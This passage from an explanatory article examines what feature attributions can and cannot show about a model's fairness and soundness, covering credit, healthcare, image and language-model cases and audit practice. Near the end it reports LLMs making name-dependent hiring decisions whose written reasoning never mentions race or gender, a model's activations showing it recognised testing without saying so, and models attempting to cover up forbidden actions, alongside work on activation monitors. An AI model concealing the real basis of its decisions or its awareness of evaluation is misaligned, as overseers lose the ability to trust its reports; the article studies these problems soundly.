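The attribution signal did much worse than chance. Barach argues this is because it ignores the threshold. Protected features may account for most of the attribution for a candidate far below the threshold, who would be rejected with or without their effect, while even a small effect can decide the outcome for someone close to it.

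Barach concludes that attribution sizes alone are unsuitable for this task, but the experiment tested only the protected features' share of the total. In a logistic regression, the signed attributions of the protected features, measured from the reference values, add up exactly to the change in log odds. An auditor could combine that sum with the distance to the threshold to get the right answer. The figure of 0.963 is also inflated, because the same recalculation defines which decisions count as changed. Anyone who has the new score can check directly whether it crosses the threshold.

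The size of the change is still useful for deciding which cases people should review first. In 0.9 per cent of cases, a rejected candidate would have passed with the reference values. Reviewing the 5 per cent of decisions with the largest changes found 55 per cent of these candidates, compared with 6 per cent for a random review. However, in most of the decisions that changed, a successful candidate would have failed with the reference values, which were supposedly privileged. For each of these candidates, replacing at least one value must have lowered the model's score, so the choice of reference values deserves as much scrutiny as the choice of background data.

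### What a feature's contribution leaves open

A large contribution doesn't show whether using the feature is justified. Z accounts for the whole gap in approval rates whether or not it predicts repayment, but if it doesn't, a lender has no good argument for using it.

A contribution also does not show why the groups differ on the feature. According to SHAP's documentation, the decomposition looks the same whether women's incomes are misreported or really lower. Better records would fix misreporting, but a real difference requires a decision about how to treat it. *Decomposing Discrimination* (2026) tries to separate such explanations with a causal analysis of US mortgage refusals. It estimates that race raises the refusal rate by 1.9 percentage points directly and by 6.1 points through factors such as debt and credit score. SHAP attributed only 0.8 points to race, and its attributions to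 debt and credit score mixed genuine credit risk with the effects of structural inequality. The causal estimates depend on assumptions about which factors influence which others, and attributions cannot supply those assumptions.

Contributions that cancel need an explanation too. In the simulated lender's data, they came from two separate errors. In the college example, the test contributes 10 points in favour of group A, and membership corrects this fault by contributing 10 points in favour of group B. Both decompositions add up to zero, so only someone who knows the data can tell which one should cause concern.

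Finally, the feature with the largest contribution is not necessarily the one to remove. In *Attributing Fair Decisions with Attention Interventions*, Mehrabi, Gupta and colleagues (2021) test removal directly, using a neural network that gives each feature a weight. They set one weight at a time to zero and measure accuracy and fairness again. They find that proxies sometimes contribute more to unfairness than the protected attribute. Zeroing a weight shows how the existing network behaves without that feature, but a retrained network may rely on another proxy, as the income model did when Begley and colleagues suppressed its use of sex.

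Barach tried reversing every decision that the protected features had changed. Women had passed the screening 8 per cent as often as men, and the correction raised this to 45 per cent. A gap remained because education and working hours correlate with the protected attributes.

Closing a gap can also leave people worse off. Amri-Jouidel and colleagues note that if a feature helps both groups but helps men more, reducing its influence narrows the gap by lowering both groups' acceptance rates. If it helps men and harms women, reducing its influence can improve women's results. The difference between the groups looks the same in both cases, so an auditor needs the figures for each group. When the researchers corrected their income model for equalised odds, the gap in true positive rates fell from 24 to about 2 percentage points. The rate for women rose from roughly 60 to 66 per cent, but the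 rate for men fell from roughly 84 to 69 per cent, so most of the narrowing came from recognising fewer high-earning men.

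## Why can attributions not show that a model is sound?

A model is sound if its target, data, method and tested performance justify the use people make of it. A model can treat every group alike and still be unsound, for example because it predicts the wrong thing for everyone. Someone who wants to know whether a model is sound has to ask at least five questions:

- Does the label record what the model's users actually want to know?
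- Do the training data represent the people on whom they will use it?
- Has information about the outcome leaked into the features?
- Does the model perform well on new cases?
- Does a good prediction justify the decision that follows from it?

An attribution can help reveal a fault in a model only if the fault gives some feature a score that a reader finds strange, and many serious faults don't.

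### A health programme that predicted cost instead of need

American health systems offer extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments, to patients with complex needs. Places are limited, so many systems use commercial algorithms to choose patients. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, examined a widely used one. The algorithm uses the previous year's insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, medications and costs, but not race. Patients with risk scores above the 97th percentile qualify automatically, and doctors consider others above the 55th.

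The researchers had the scores, later costs and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. Among patients at the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. At the same score, Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia.

The label caused this gap. The health systems wanted to find the patients with the greatest needs, but the developers trained the algorithm to predict total medical costs. Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including barriers to getting care, discrimination and lower trust in the health system. An accurate prediction of cost therefore understated Black patients' needs.

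To estimate the gap's effect on the programme, the researchers simulated a selection without it. They replaced healthier White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients on either side were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients among those who qualified automatically from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. The simulation used illnesses recorded during the year that the algorithm was supposed to predict. A real algorithm has to rank patients in advance, so it would probably change the share by less.

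The researchers also trained three algorithms of their own, which differed only in the label. All three excluded race. The table describes the 3 per cent of patients whom each algorithm scored highest:

| Label | Their share of all costs | Their share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
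| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label from cost to illness nearly doubled the share of Black patients. The manufacturer confirmed the problem in its own data on 3.7 million patients, where Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. A new label that combined health and cost reduced this excess by 84 per cent, to 7,758.

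### Why a plot of that model would have looked reasonable

If the hospital had drawn a SHAP plot of the algorithm, the top features would probably have been last year's costs, serious diagnoses and medications, as a doctor would expect, and the plot would have had no bar for race.

The attributions of individual patients would have looked sensible too. A simplified model might add 50 cents to the predicted cost for every dollar by which last year's costs exceeded the average. Suppose two patients are equally ill, but the first had costs $3,000 above the average, while the second had trouble getting appointments and had costs only $1,000 above it. Last year's costs get an attribution of +$1,500 for the first patient and +$500 for the second. These attributions would be the same if the second patient had simply needed less care.

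Using the recorded outcomes would not have helped, because they were also costs, and SAGE would have credited the features for predicting cost. The algorithm was well calibrated by race. At the median score, Black patients later had costs of $5,147 and White patients $4,995. The researchers found the fault by comparing the scores with medical records, which provided a measure of need that the developers had not used as the label.

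An alert reader might still have noticed the words "predicted cost" on the plot's axis and asked whether cost is the same as need. That is the right question, but it comes from the definition of the label rather than from the attributions.

### Missing people and leaked outcomes

Attributions also don't show when a model is being used on people unlike those in its training data. Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues (2026) cite evidence in *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* that an algorithm trained mainly on Western populations can perform poorly in underrepresented groups. Such a model still produces a score for everyone, and the attributions for each score still sum correctly.

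Suppose a linear model adds half a point of risk for every year of age, and its developers trained it on patients between 40 and 70 whose average age was 55. For a 20-year-old, age gets an attribution of −17.5 points. The bar in the plot looks like any other, but the training data include nobody under 40, so they can't show whether risk keeps falling at the same rate below that age. A count of training cases by age would reveal the problem.

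Leakage means that a feature contains information that won't exist yet when people use the model. For example, doctors often treat a collapsed lung with a drain, which then appears in later chest X-rays. A model that learns to recognise drains will do well on a hospital's archive but may miss undiagnosed patients. *Detecting shortcuts in medical images* (2023) provides annotations for a set of X-rays of collapsed lungs with drains, which developers can use to test for this shortcut.

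A heatmap could show a radiologist that a model concentrates on the drain. Leaks in tables of records are harder to see. If antibiotics rank first in the attributions of a model that predicts pneumonia, the model may be using prescriptions that doctors wrote after the diagnosis. A doctor may still find the ranking natural, since pneumonia patients take antibiotics. The prescription dates would show whether there is a leak, but a SHAP plot doesn't include them.

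Some leaks involve no particular feature. If the same patients appear in both the training and the test data, the model can score well by memorizing them. The measured accuracy is then too high, but no bar in the attribution plot looks unusual.

### Performance on new cases

A score's attributions don't depend on whether the prediction comes true, so they cannot show how accurate a model is. Padmanabhan and colleagues trained two kinds of model on heart disease data and found that both relied heavily on the type of chest pain and on the slope of one part of the heart's electrical trace, which cardiologists also use. The paper stresses that this agreement with cardiologists doesn't show how well either model predicts. Measuring that requires testing it on cases held back from training, and the researchers held none back because the paper only demonstrates explanation methods.

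Even a test on held-back cases can mislead. Delzer and Bender point out that such cases often contain the same accidental correlations as the training data, so a model that exploits them still scores well. In the watermark experiment by Clark and colleagues, the networks that had learned the shortcut outscored the others when the test pictures had the same pattern of watermarks as the training pictures, so a developer who chose the highest-scoring network would have chosen one that relied on the watermarks.

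Imaging Technology News reported in 2021 that several models for detecting COVID-19 in chest X-rays relied on text markers and the patient's position, which were specific to each collection of images. Testing a model on X-rays from another hospital can reveal this reliance.

Without outside data, developers can look for cases in which a suspected cue and the true label disagree. *UNMASK* (2026) does this for text classifiers. Suppose a film director's name appears mostly in positive reviews. The method compares how often the model calls negative reviews positive when they mention the director and when they do not. If the model makes this error on 60 of 200 negative reviews with the name and 200 of 2,000 without it, the rates are 30 and 10 per cent, which is far too large a difference to be chance.

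The reviews that mention the director might be harder to classify for some other reason, so *UNMASK* uses this comparison only as a screen before testing altered texts. The screen needs the true labels to identify the negative reviews.

### Whether the use is justified

A correct prediction may still be a poor basis for a decision. The patients with the greatest needs may not benefit most from the programme, although Obermeyer and colleagues note that health systems assume they will. A very ill patient may already have excellent care, so another nurse might change little. Attributions explain why a model predicts high costs or poor health. To learn whether the programme helps, researchers have to compare similar patients with and without it.

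### A useful feature that is unrelated to the outcome

A good model can also produce a plot that looks wrong. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) describes a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure depends on age, so the model needs a patient's age to judge whether a reading is unusual. Age then gets a substantial attribution, although the disease is equally common at every age.

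Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor. On its own it carries no information about the outcome, but it helps a model to remove noise from another feature. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, illustrate this with an outcome of +1 or −1 and two features, which one can think of as a reading and a noise sensor:

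reading = outcome + noise

sensor = noise

The best model subtracts the sensor from the reading, which leaves exactly the outcome. If the noise is also +1 or −1, equally often and independently of the outcome, there are four equally common cases:

| Outcome | Noise | Reading | Sensor | Score | Attribution of reading | Attribution of sensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 2 | 1 | +1 | +2 | −1 |
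| +1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| −1 | +1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | −2 | −1 | −1 | −2 | +1 |

The sensor shows +1 as often when the outcome is +1 as when it is −1, so the sensor alone doesn't help predict the outcome. But its mean absolute interventional SHAP value is 1, the same as the reading's. Conditional SHAP also gives the sensor some credit, assigning 0.25 to it and 0.75 to the reading. Wilming and colleagues prove similar results for LIME, integrated gradients and permutation importance, and note that a suppressor such as the sensor can have more than twice the weight of the informative feature.

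These attributions correctly show that the model uses the sensor. Without it, a reading of 0 would fit both outcomes and accuracy would fall from 100 to 75 per cent. But it would be a mistake to conclude that the sensor is related to the outcome. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) argues that nobody should call a feature important unless it has a statistical relationship with the outcome. That rule is sensible for a scientist looking for risk factors, but it would mislead an engineer who wants to know which inputs the model needs.

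Some methods do give the sensor zero. One of them, Pattern, measures how each feature varies with the model's score, and gives 1 to the reading and 0 to the sensor. But Pattern can also give a nonzero attribution to a feature that the model ignores, if that feature correlates with the score.

Suppressors also make discrimination harder to detect. Haufe and colleagues point out that a hiring model may give weight to a protected attribute just to remove its influence from other features, much as the college corrected its biased test.

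The sensor example is deliberately simple, with a linear model and a suppressor completely unrelated to the outcome. Wilming and colleagues don't expect real suppressors to be completely unrelated to it. It is unclear how often real suppressors rank high in practice.

### Do explanations help people find faults they don't suspect?

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested this with networks they had made faulty on purpose. The networks estimated bone age from X-rays of hands, graded arthritis in X-rays of knees or recognised dog breeds. During training, the researchers added a signal (a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background) to the pictures of one class. They counted a network as faulty if adding the signal to other pictures moved more than 85 per cent of them into that class, and as normal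 if it moved fewer than 10 per cent.

They then compared heatmaps on a scale of visual similarity, where 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and above 0.75 is high. For bone age, the ideal heatmap of a faulty network would highlight only the tag. The actual heatmaps scored 0.65 to 0.81 against this ideal, depending on the attribution method, so someone who suspected the tag could confirm it. But the heatmaps of normal networks also scored 0.46 to 0.61 against the same ideal, so they could raise a false alarm. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background, even to someone looking for it.

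An engineer who doesn't know about the tag may examine only X-rays without it. On these, the heatmaps of faulty and normal networks looked different for three of the four methods, with a similarity of only 0.35 to 0.39. But the engineer cannot identify the tag as the problem from X-rays that don't contain it. The engineer would also need a normal network for comparison, and two networks may differ for reasons unrelated to the tag.

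In a second experiment, 200 people rated whether they would recommend a dog breed classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half of them had trained a model before. The researchers warned some participants about possible misleading signals and left the others uninformed. Participants saw attributions from a method called SmoothGrad, concept scores from TCAV, the training pictures with the most influence on a prediction, or no explanation. The table gives the median ratings:

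| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only people who had both a warning and TCAV scores rejected the faulty model. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods was effective for people without a warning. This slightly understates the effect of SmoothGrad, since people without a warning who saw its attributions gave the faulty model a median rating of 3 and the normal one 4. The attributions seem to have caused some doubt, but a median of 3 would not stop a hospital from using a faulty model.

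*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) measures how much information explanations contain about whether a network relies on a false signal. It finds that they often contain a lot, but in forms that people can't perceive. Software might therefore detect faults that people miss in the same heatmaps, but it would need example explanations from both faulty and normal networks to learn the difference.

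People can overlook a model's fault even when an explanation makes it visible. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues asked clinicians in 13 American states to diagnose patients with the help of a model, and randomly chose who would see explanations. A standard model with explanations raised the clinicians' accuracy by 4.4 points. A deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, and explanations did not restore the lost accuracy. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, some of these explanations highlighted irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80.

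### Why implausible attributions are stronger evidence than plausible ones

Explanations have nevertheless exposed serious faults. Padmanabhan and colleagues describe a model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to have complications. Doctors know that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, so the result needed investigation. The patients with asthma had done well because they received more aggressive care, and a hospital that trusted the model might have withheld that care. The readmission model that appeared to treat a long hospital stay as protective was similar.

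A strange attribution is useful because it names a feature that someone can look up in the records or change in an experiment. A reasonable plot gives no such lead. It is also weaker evidence because many faults leave the plot looking reasonable, as the wrong label did in the health programme. Suppose that an auditor examines 100 sound and 100 unsound models, with these invented but not absurd results:

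| | Plausible plot | Implausible plot |
|---|---|---|
| Sound models | 90 | 10 |
| Unsound models | 70 | 30 |

Before looking at a plot, the auditor would give any of these models a 50 per cent chance of being sound. A plausible plot raises that chance only to 56 per cent, since 90 of the 160 models with plausible plots are sound. An implausible plot raises the chance that the model is unsound from 50 to 75 per cent, since 30 of the 40 models with such plots are unsound.

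This difference depends on how rarely sound models produce implausible plots. If suppressors made the plots of 25 of the 100 sound models implausible, an implausible plot would mean only a 55 per cent chance of a fault (30 out of 55). Haufe and colleagues also warn that an expert could reject a correct explanation because the model uses a genuine pattern that nobody has discovered yet. An implausible attribution is therefore a reason to investigate a model before discarding it.

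A plausible plot is even weaker evidence if the developers have used it to edit the model. Suppose the developers of all 200 models delete every feature that looks odd and retrain until nothing looks odd. Every model would then have a plausible plot. Some deletions would remove real faults and others would remove useful suppressors, but the auditor could no longer use the plots to tell the sound models from the unsound ones.

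## Do the same limits hold for language models?

The same limits hold for language models, and combining attributions is harder because text has no fixed columns. The income column in a bank's table means the same thing in every row, but the fifth word of a prompt (the text a person gives a language model) may be a name in one prompt and a verb in the next.

Averaging attributions by word instead of by position helps only a little. Most words are absent from most texts, and a word that recurs can play a different role each time. In a classifier of abusive comments, "kill" might have an attribution of +0.6 in a threat and −0.1 in "these shoes kill my feet", and the average of +0.25 would not describe its role in either comment.

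Some researchers avoid this problem by tracking only a short list of words, such as names of races or religions. Others build all their sentences from one template, so that the second word is always the subject. A more ambitious approach is to look for concepts that recur inside the model and use those as columns.

### Columns made from a model's internal activity

For every token (a word or part of a word), each layer of a language model produces a long list of numbers, its activations. A single number in the list often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore train a second network, such as a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the list as a sum:

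activations = strength 1 × direction 1 + strength 2 × direction 2 + … + constant + error

Each direction is an internal feature, and training pushes most of the strengths to zero for any one token. Researchers read the texts in which an internal feature's strength is highest, then name the feature. The internal features are the same for every prompt, so each feature could serve as a column.

However, the columns may not match the concepts people care about. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, describes twelve prompts that the model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during". No internal feature was active on all twelve. If three features split the prompts equally, each would have a third of the average effect that a single "during" feature would have. Features also became narrower as the second network grew, but a smaller network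 captures less of what the model does.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers can often do without the second network. Almost none of the last-layer neurons in an older image model were easy to interpret, but after ordinary improvements to the architecture, 99 to 100 per cent were. Cammarata believes people can now understand most neurons in very large models too, but calls this a working hypothesis. If it is right, the columns would be parts of the model itself.

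### An attribution graph for one prompt

Ameisen and colleagues use internal features to describe how a model arrived at one output for one prompt:

1. Train a second network to imitate the part of each layer that processes tokens separately. The largest one for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million internal features.
2. Run the prompt with the imitation in place of the original parts, and add back its errors so that the output is exactly the same. Hold the attention patterns fixed. These determine how much information each token takes from earlier ones.
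3. For every pair of active features, multiply the strength of the earlier one by the weight that connects it to the later one. This is the earlier feature's contribution.
4. Remove the features that have little influence on the output. This typically leaves a tenth of them and loses about 20 per cent of the explained behaviour.
5. Suppress some of the remaining features in the original model, and check that the output changes as the graph predicts.

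When the attention patterns are held fixed, the contributions to a feature add up to its total input, much as SHAP values add up to a prediction minus the average prediction.

In one example, a smaller model completes "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball". The graph has two main paths, one that starts at "plays" and "sport" and favours sports in general, and one that starts at the name and favours basketball over football. Suppressing the features at the start of either path greatly affected the answer but had less effect on the other path, which supports the graph.

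Holding attention fixed can leave out the most important step. For a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced the answer "B" to a feature for tokens that follow "(B)", but didn't show how the model had picked 1945. *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), Anthropic's announcement of its software for open models, described the graphs as only partially revealing a model's steps. Like an explanation of a single loan decision, a graph for one prompt doesn't show what the model does with other inputs.

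### Connections that don't depend on the prompt

*Circuit Tracing* also looks for connections that stay the same for every prompt. Each internal feature adds its direction to a shared list of numbers that later layers read. The raw weight between two features measures how well the direction the earlier one writes matches the direction the later one reads.

Millions of features share the same list of numbers, so almost every pair has some connection, a problem called interference. Two features that are never active on the same text can have a large raw weight between them, although that weight never affects the model's behaviour. For a feature that makes the model name a game, many of the largest raw weights connected it to features with no clear relation to games.

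Ameisen and colleagues therefore reweight each connection by how the two features are active together over a dataset:

reweighted connection = raw weight × average(source strength × target strength) / average(target strength)

The factor after the raw weight is the source's average strength, counting most the tokens on which the target is strongest. Four invented sources for one target show how this helps and where it fails:

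| Source | Raw weight | Average strength when the target is active | Reweighted connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated, never active with the target | 2.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Related, often active with the target | 0.5 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| Strongly active on nearly every token | 0.05 | 40 | 2.0 |
| Prevents the target from becoming active | −2.0 | 0 | 0 |

Reweighting removes the interference in the first row, and more of the game feature's top connections made sense afterward. But the source in the third row now ranks first, even though its raw weight is a tenth of the related source's. Ameisen and colleagues found many such cases, where a tiny weight became a strong connection. The source in the last row disappears even though it matters a great deal, because a feature that reliably blocks another is never active at the same time as it. The measure also leaves out all influence that passes through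 attention.

The raw weights were much clearer for simple addition. The researchers ran the model on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and kept only the features active on at least ten. Most of the remaining connections were interpretable. For instance, a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9 fed into features for sums that end in 5. When the researchers suppressed the "ends in 6" features for 36 + 59, the model answered 98 instead of 95.

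Addition is easy because someone can list every case, as in the loan model with eight kinds of applicant. Even here, the researchers at first mislabelled some features when they had only example texts to go by. Outside such narrow domains, they found most prompt-independent connections difficult to understand.

### Averaging effects over a set of examples

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) chose the behaviour first and then averaged over examples of it. One behaviour was matching a verb to its subject. For the pair "The teacher" and "The teachers", they measured how strongly the model prefers "are" to "is". They then set one internal feature to the strength it has for the other phrase and recorded how much this preference changed. Doing this for every feature would take too long, so they estimated the changes from slopes, as integrated gradients does.

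For sentences built from a template, where each position has a consistent role, they averaged a feature's effects at each position across sentences. For other texts, they summed the feature's effects over all the tokens in each text, then averaged these sums over texts. For example, if a feature has an effect of +0.3 at one token and −0.1 at another, its effect for that text is +0.2.

Unlike plain averages of SHAP values, these averages don't automatically cancel, because each effect is measured relative to a correct answer. But a feature that helps in half of the examples and does equal harm in the rest still has an average effect of zero.

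The features with the largest average effects form a circuit. To test it, Marks and colleagues set everything outside the circuit to its average value. Fewer than 100 components preserved most of the model's performance at matching verbs to their subjects, whereas circuits made of neurons needed about 1,500 to preserve half. The comparison favors the internal features because their circuits also include error terms, each combining everything the features miss at one point in the model.

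An average over examples can also merge different mechanisms. Marks and colleagues used software to group texts in which the model seemed to be doing the same thing. In one group, the model continued a sequence, such as following "A3" with "A4". The circuit for that group included both general features for "the next item" and narrow ones that copy specific patterns.

The most practical test concerned gender. The researchers trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, but all the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women. They then read through the 67 internal features in its circuit, judged 55 irrelevant to the profession and removed them. They tested the result on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses:

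| Classifier | Correct about profession | Output matches gender | Correct in the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features removed | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| 55 features removed, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

Averaged effects succeeded here in finding the features without balanced data, but the researchers still needed balanced data, labelled by gender, to confirm that the repair had worked. The model was also very small by current standards, with 70 million parameters.

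### Biased predictions and fair models

Finding a biased prediction and choosing a fair model are different tasks. In *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) tested 16 versions of common attribution methods on both, using language models that classify online comments as toxic or not. They gave each comment a reliance score, which is the largest attribution, ignoring its sign, of any word in the comment that names a race, gender or religion.

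To measure bias directly, they swapped the group mentioned in each comment and recorded how much the model's output changed. Suppose a model gives a comment about Muslims a 90 per cent chance of being toxic, but 60 per cent when the group is changed to Christians and 70 per cent when it is changed to Jews. The average of the other two is 65 per cent, so the unfairness of this prediction is 25 percentage points.

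The better attribution methods were good at finding such predictions. Wang and colleagues took 4,000 predictions that Qwen3-4B, a small model, made about race-related comments, and flagged the half with the highest reliance scores. The flagged predictions had an average unfairness of 5.02 points, compared with 0.09 for the rest. When the researchers instead asked Qwen3-4B to judge which predictions relied on bias, the 86 it picked were less unfair than the others. A larger model did better, but still worse than the attributions.

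The reliance scores were less useful for choosing between models. The candidates were a standard model and several versions that developers had tried to make fairer. Wang and colleagues ranked them by their average absolute reliance scores over 500 comments about race or gender, or 200 about religion, and compared this ranking with the models' unfairness on new comments. No attribution method consistently did as well as measuring unfairness directly on the first set of comments, which often takes less computation too. For the models that work from instructions, the direct measurement ranked the candidates perfectly.

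Wang and colleagues suggest that attempts to make a model fairer also change its attributions, so scores from different models aren't comparable. This is a serious problem for using average attributions as a fairness rating. Neither the attributions nor the direct measurements predicted the ranking by gaps in error rates between groups on new comments better than chance.

A model that hardly reacts to group words can still fail equalised odds. In one of the attempts, researchers trained BERT, an older language model, on extra copies of comments with the groups swapped. For race, the average unfairness fell from 3.17 to 0.50 points, but the gap between Black and White groups in the share of toxic comments that the model missed grew from 10 to 18 points.

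The researchers also trained models to give group words smaller attributions. This often made the models fairer, and most of the better methods could still find the remaining biased predictions. But attention-based explanations, which use the model's attention patterns as attributions, became much worse at finding these predictions, especially when the training had targeted those patterns.

### Hiring decisions with no trace in the stated reasoning

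Language models can also write out reasons for a decision, which seem easier to check than attributions but may reveal little. Karvonen and Marks (2025) show this in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*. They gave models real résumés, changing only the names to suggest a different race or gender, and asked them to decide which candidates to interview. In every prompt, they instructed the model not to discriminate.

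With simple prompts, the models treated the groups almost equally. The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as a description of the company culture from Meta's careers page. With these details, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash invited Black candidates more often than White ones, by 6 to 9 percentage points. Across all models and settings, the gaps reached 12 points and consistently favoured Black and female candidates.

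Asking for reasons before the decision removed the gap in the Meta test, but the gap returned when the prompt also said to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates. Karvonen and Marks searched the stated reasons for mentions of race or gender, had GPT-4o review them too, and found none. They also examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet, in a mode trained to reason at length, changed its decision when the name changed. None of that reasoning mentioned race or gender either. If such mentions occurred in 5 per cent of cases like these, a random sample of 63 would contain at least one about 96 per cent of the time.

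Removing names would not be enough. When the researchers left out names and added membership of a college's alumni network, models favoured candidates from historically Black colleges. The college may have acted as a proxy for race, although it can also indicate other things about a candidate.

Karvonen and Marks didn't compute attributions, so the experiment doesn't show whether attributions would have exposed the bias. They did use averages over a dataset to reduce it. For race and for gender, they averaged the activations for texts about each of two groups and took the difference between the two averages as a direction. If the groups' averages along the race direction are 3 and 1, the method sets every activation to the midpoint, 2, along that direction while the model runs.

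The directions came from artificial texts, but they also worked on the real résumés and on the colleges. All the gaps fell below 2.5 points, while scores on a test of general knowledge dropped by 0.1 to 3.7 points. As with the biographies, showing that the method had worked required comparing decisions between groups.

### What laboratories use in 2026

Researchers still run into the problem of averaging over unlike cases. Anthropic's Jacobian lens translates a model's internal activity into words. It uses slopes that show how activations affect later parts of the model, and it averages these slopes over many tokens with equal weight. According to *Circuits Updates* (2026), some tokens produce slopes so noisy that they spoil the average. An improved version sorts the activations into clusters, computes separate slopes for each and largely discards the clusters that give poor results. This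 version more reliably reveals the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning.

Anthropic also uses tools that describe a model's activations at a single moment. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one language model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. Anthropic used this method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases in which the model's activations indicated that it was being tested, though the model hadn't written this. The researchers checked the findings with independent methods. The descriptions can also include a user's gender when the conversation implies it, but this doesn't show that gender affects the answer.

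The interpretability teams at Anthropic and Google DeepMind have moved away from trying to explain whole models. Google DeepMind's team announced its change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote that Anthropic's team now concentrates on work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is the need to investigate particular incidents, such as attempts by models to cover up forbidden actions. Another is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading that reasoning may catch fewer faults. Lindsey therefore considers it more urgent to improve, test and deploy monitors that inspect a model's activations directly.

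## What must be examined to judge whether a model is fair and sound?

To judge whether a model is fair and sound, an auditor has to examine its purpose, the label it predicts, its training data, the choices its developers made, its error rates on new cases, and what happens once people use it. The order matters because later steps depend on earlier ones. For example, comparing error rates between groups is of little use if the label records the wrong thing.

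### Purpose and label

The auditor first needs a written account of the decision the model will inform, the action that follows from a high score, and the exact definition of the label. The auditor then compares the label with evidence the developers didn't use, as researchers did when they checked a health programme's cost predictions against medical records.

If people assigned the labels, the labels can be checked by having two of those people label the same cases independently. Suppose two caseworkers each decide whether 100 welfare applications deserve an investigation, and they disagree about 20. If every application has a right answer, exactly one of them is wrong whenever they disagree, so at least one caseworker has made ten or more mistakes. A model trained on such labels can learn the mistakes, and a test against the same labels will count them as correct.

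Attributions help little at this step. An odd feature at the top of a ranking may lead someone to question the label, but the attributions would be the same whether or not an investigation is a reasonable response to a high score.

### Training data

The auditor needs to know where the training data came from, who assigned the labels and who is missing. Comparing the data with official statistics can show who is missing. In *Applied and Filtered*, Galdón-Clavell (2026) audited Barcelona Activa, the city's employment agency, whose staff search for candidates on a commercial platform, TalentClue, and draw up shortlists for employers. The audit covered about 497,000 pairings of a candidate with a vacancy from 2017 to 2022. None of the candidates was 55 or older, although this age group made up 15.6 per cent of the city's labour force.

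Attributions to age could not have revealed this, because attributions exist only for people with a record. They are more useful for finding errors in existing records, such as the impossible blood pressures one developer noticed while comparing feature rankings.

### Decisions during development

Developers choose the features, the threshold, any correction for bias and the version they release. An auditor needs a dated record of the alternatives they tried, with the results for each group. Without it, the auditor can't tell whether a good result is only the best of many attempts. Suppose an unfair model has a 20 per cent chance of passing a fairness test by luck. If the developers try ten such models, and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.8^10, or 89 per cent.

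Attributions are most useful at this stage, because developers can still change the model. Attributions can reveal that an input leaks the outcome or that the model uses sex directly, and they can suggest which inputs to alter in an experiment. But they usually explain the score, so they can't show whether the threshold is good. The threshold can change the gap between groups, as it did in the Glasgow lung disease model.

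### Error rates on new cases

The auditor then compares selection rates and error rates between groups, using cases that played no part in development. Each figure needs a margin of error. Suppose a model selects 30 per cent of 500 men and 25 per cent of 500 women. The ratio of the rates is 0.25 / 0.30 = 0.83, which is above the 0.8 threshold used in American employment law, known as the four-fifths rule. The difference is 5 percentage points, and its 95 per cent margin of error is

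1.96 × √(0.30 × 0.70 / 500 + 0.25 × 0.75 / 500) = 0.055

The true difference could therefore be anywhere from −0.5 to 10.5 points. The following table shows how the intervals narrow if the rates stay at 30 and 25 per cent:

| People per group | 95% interval for the difference | 95% interval for the ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | −0.5 to 10.5 points | 0.68 to 1.02 |
| 5,000 | 3.3 to 6.7 points | 0.78 to 0.89 |
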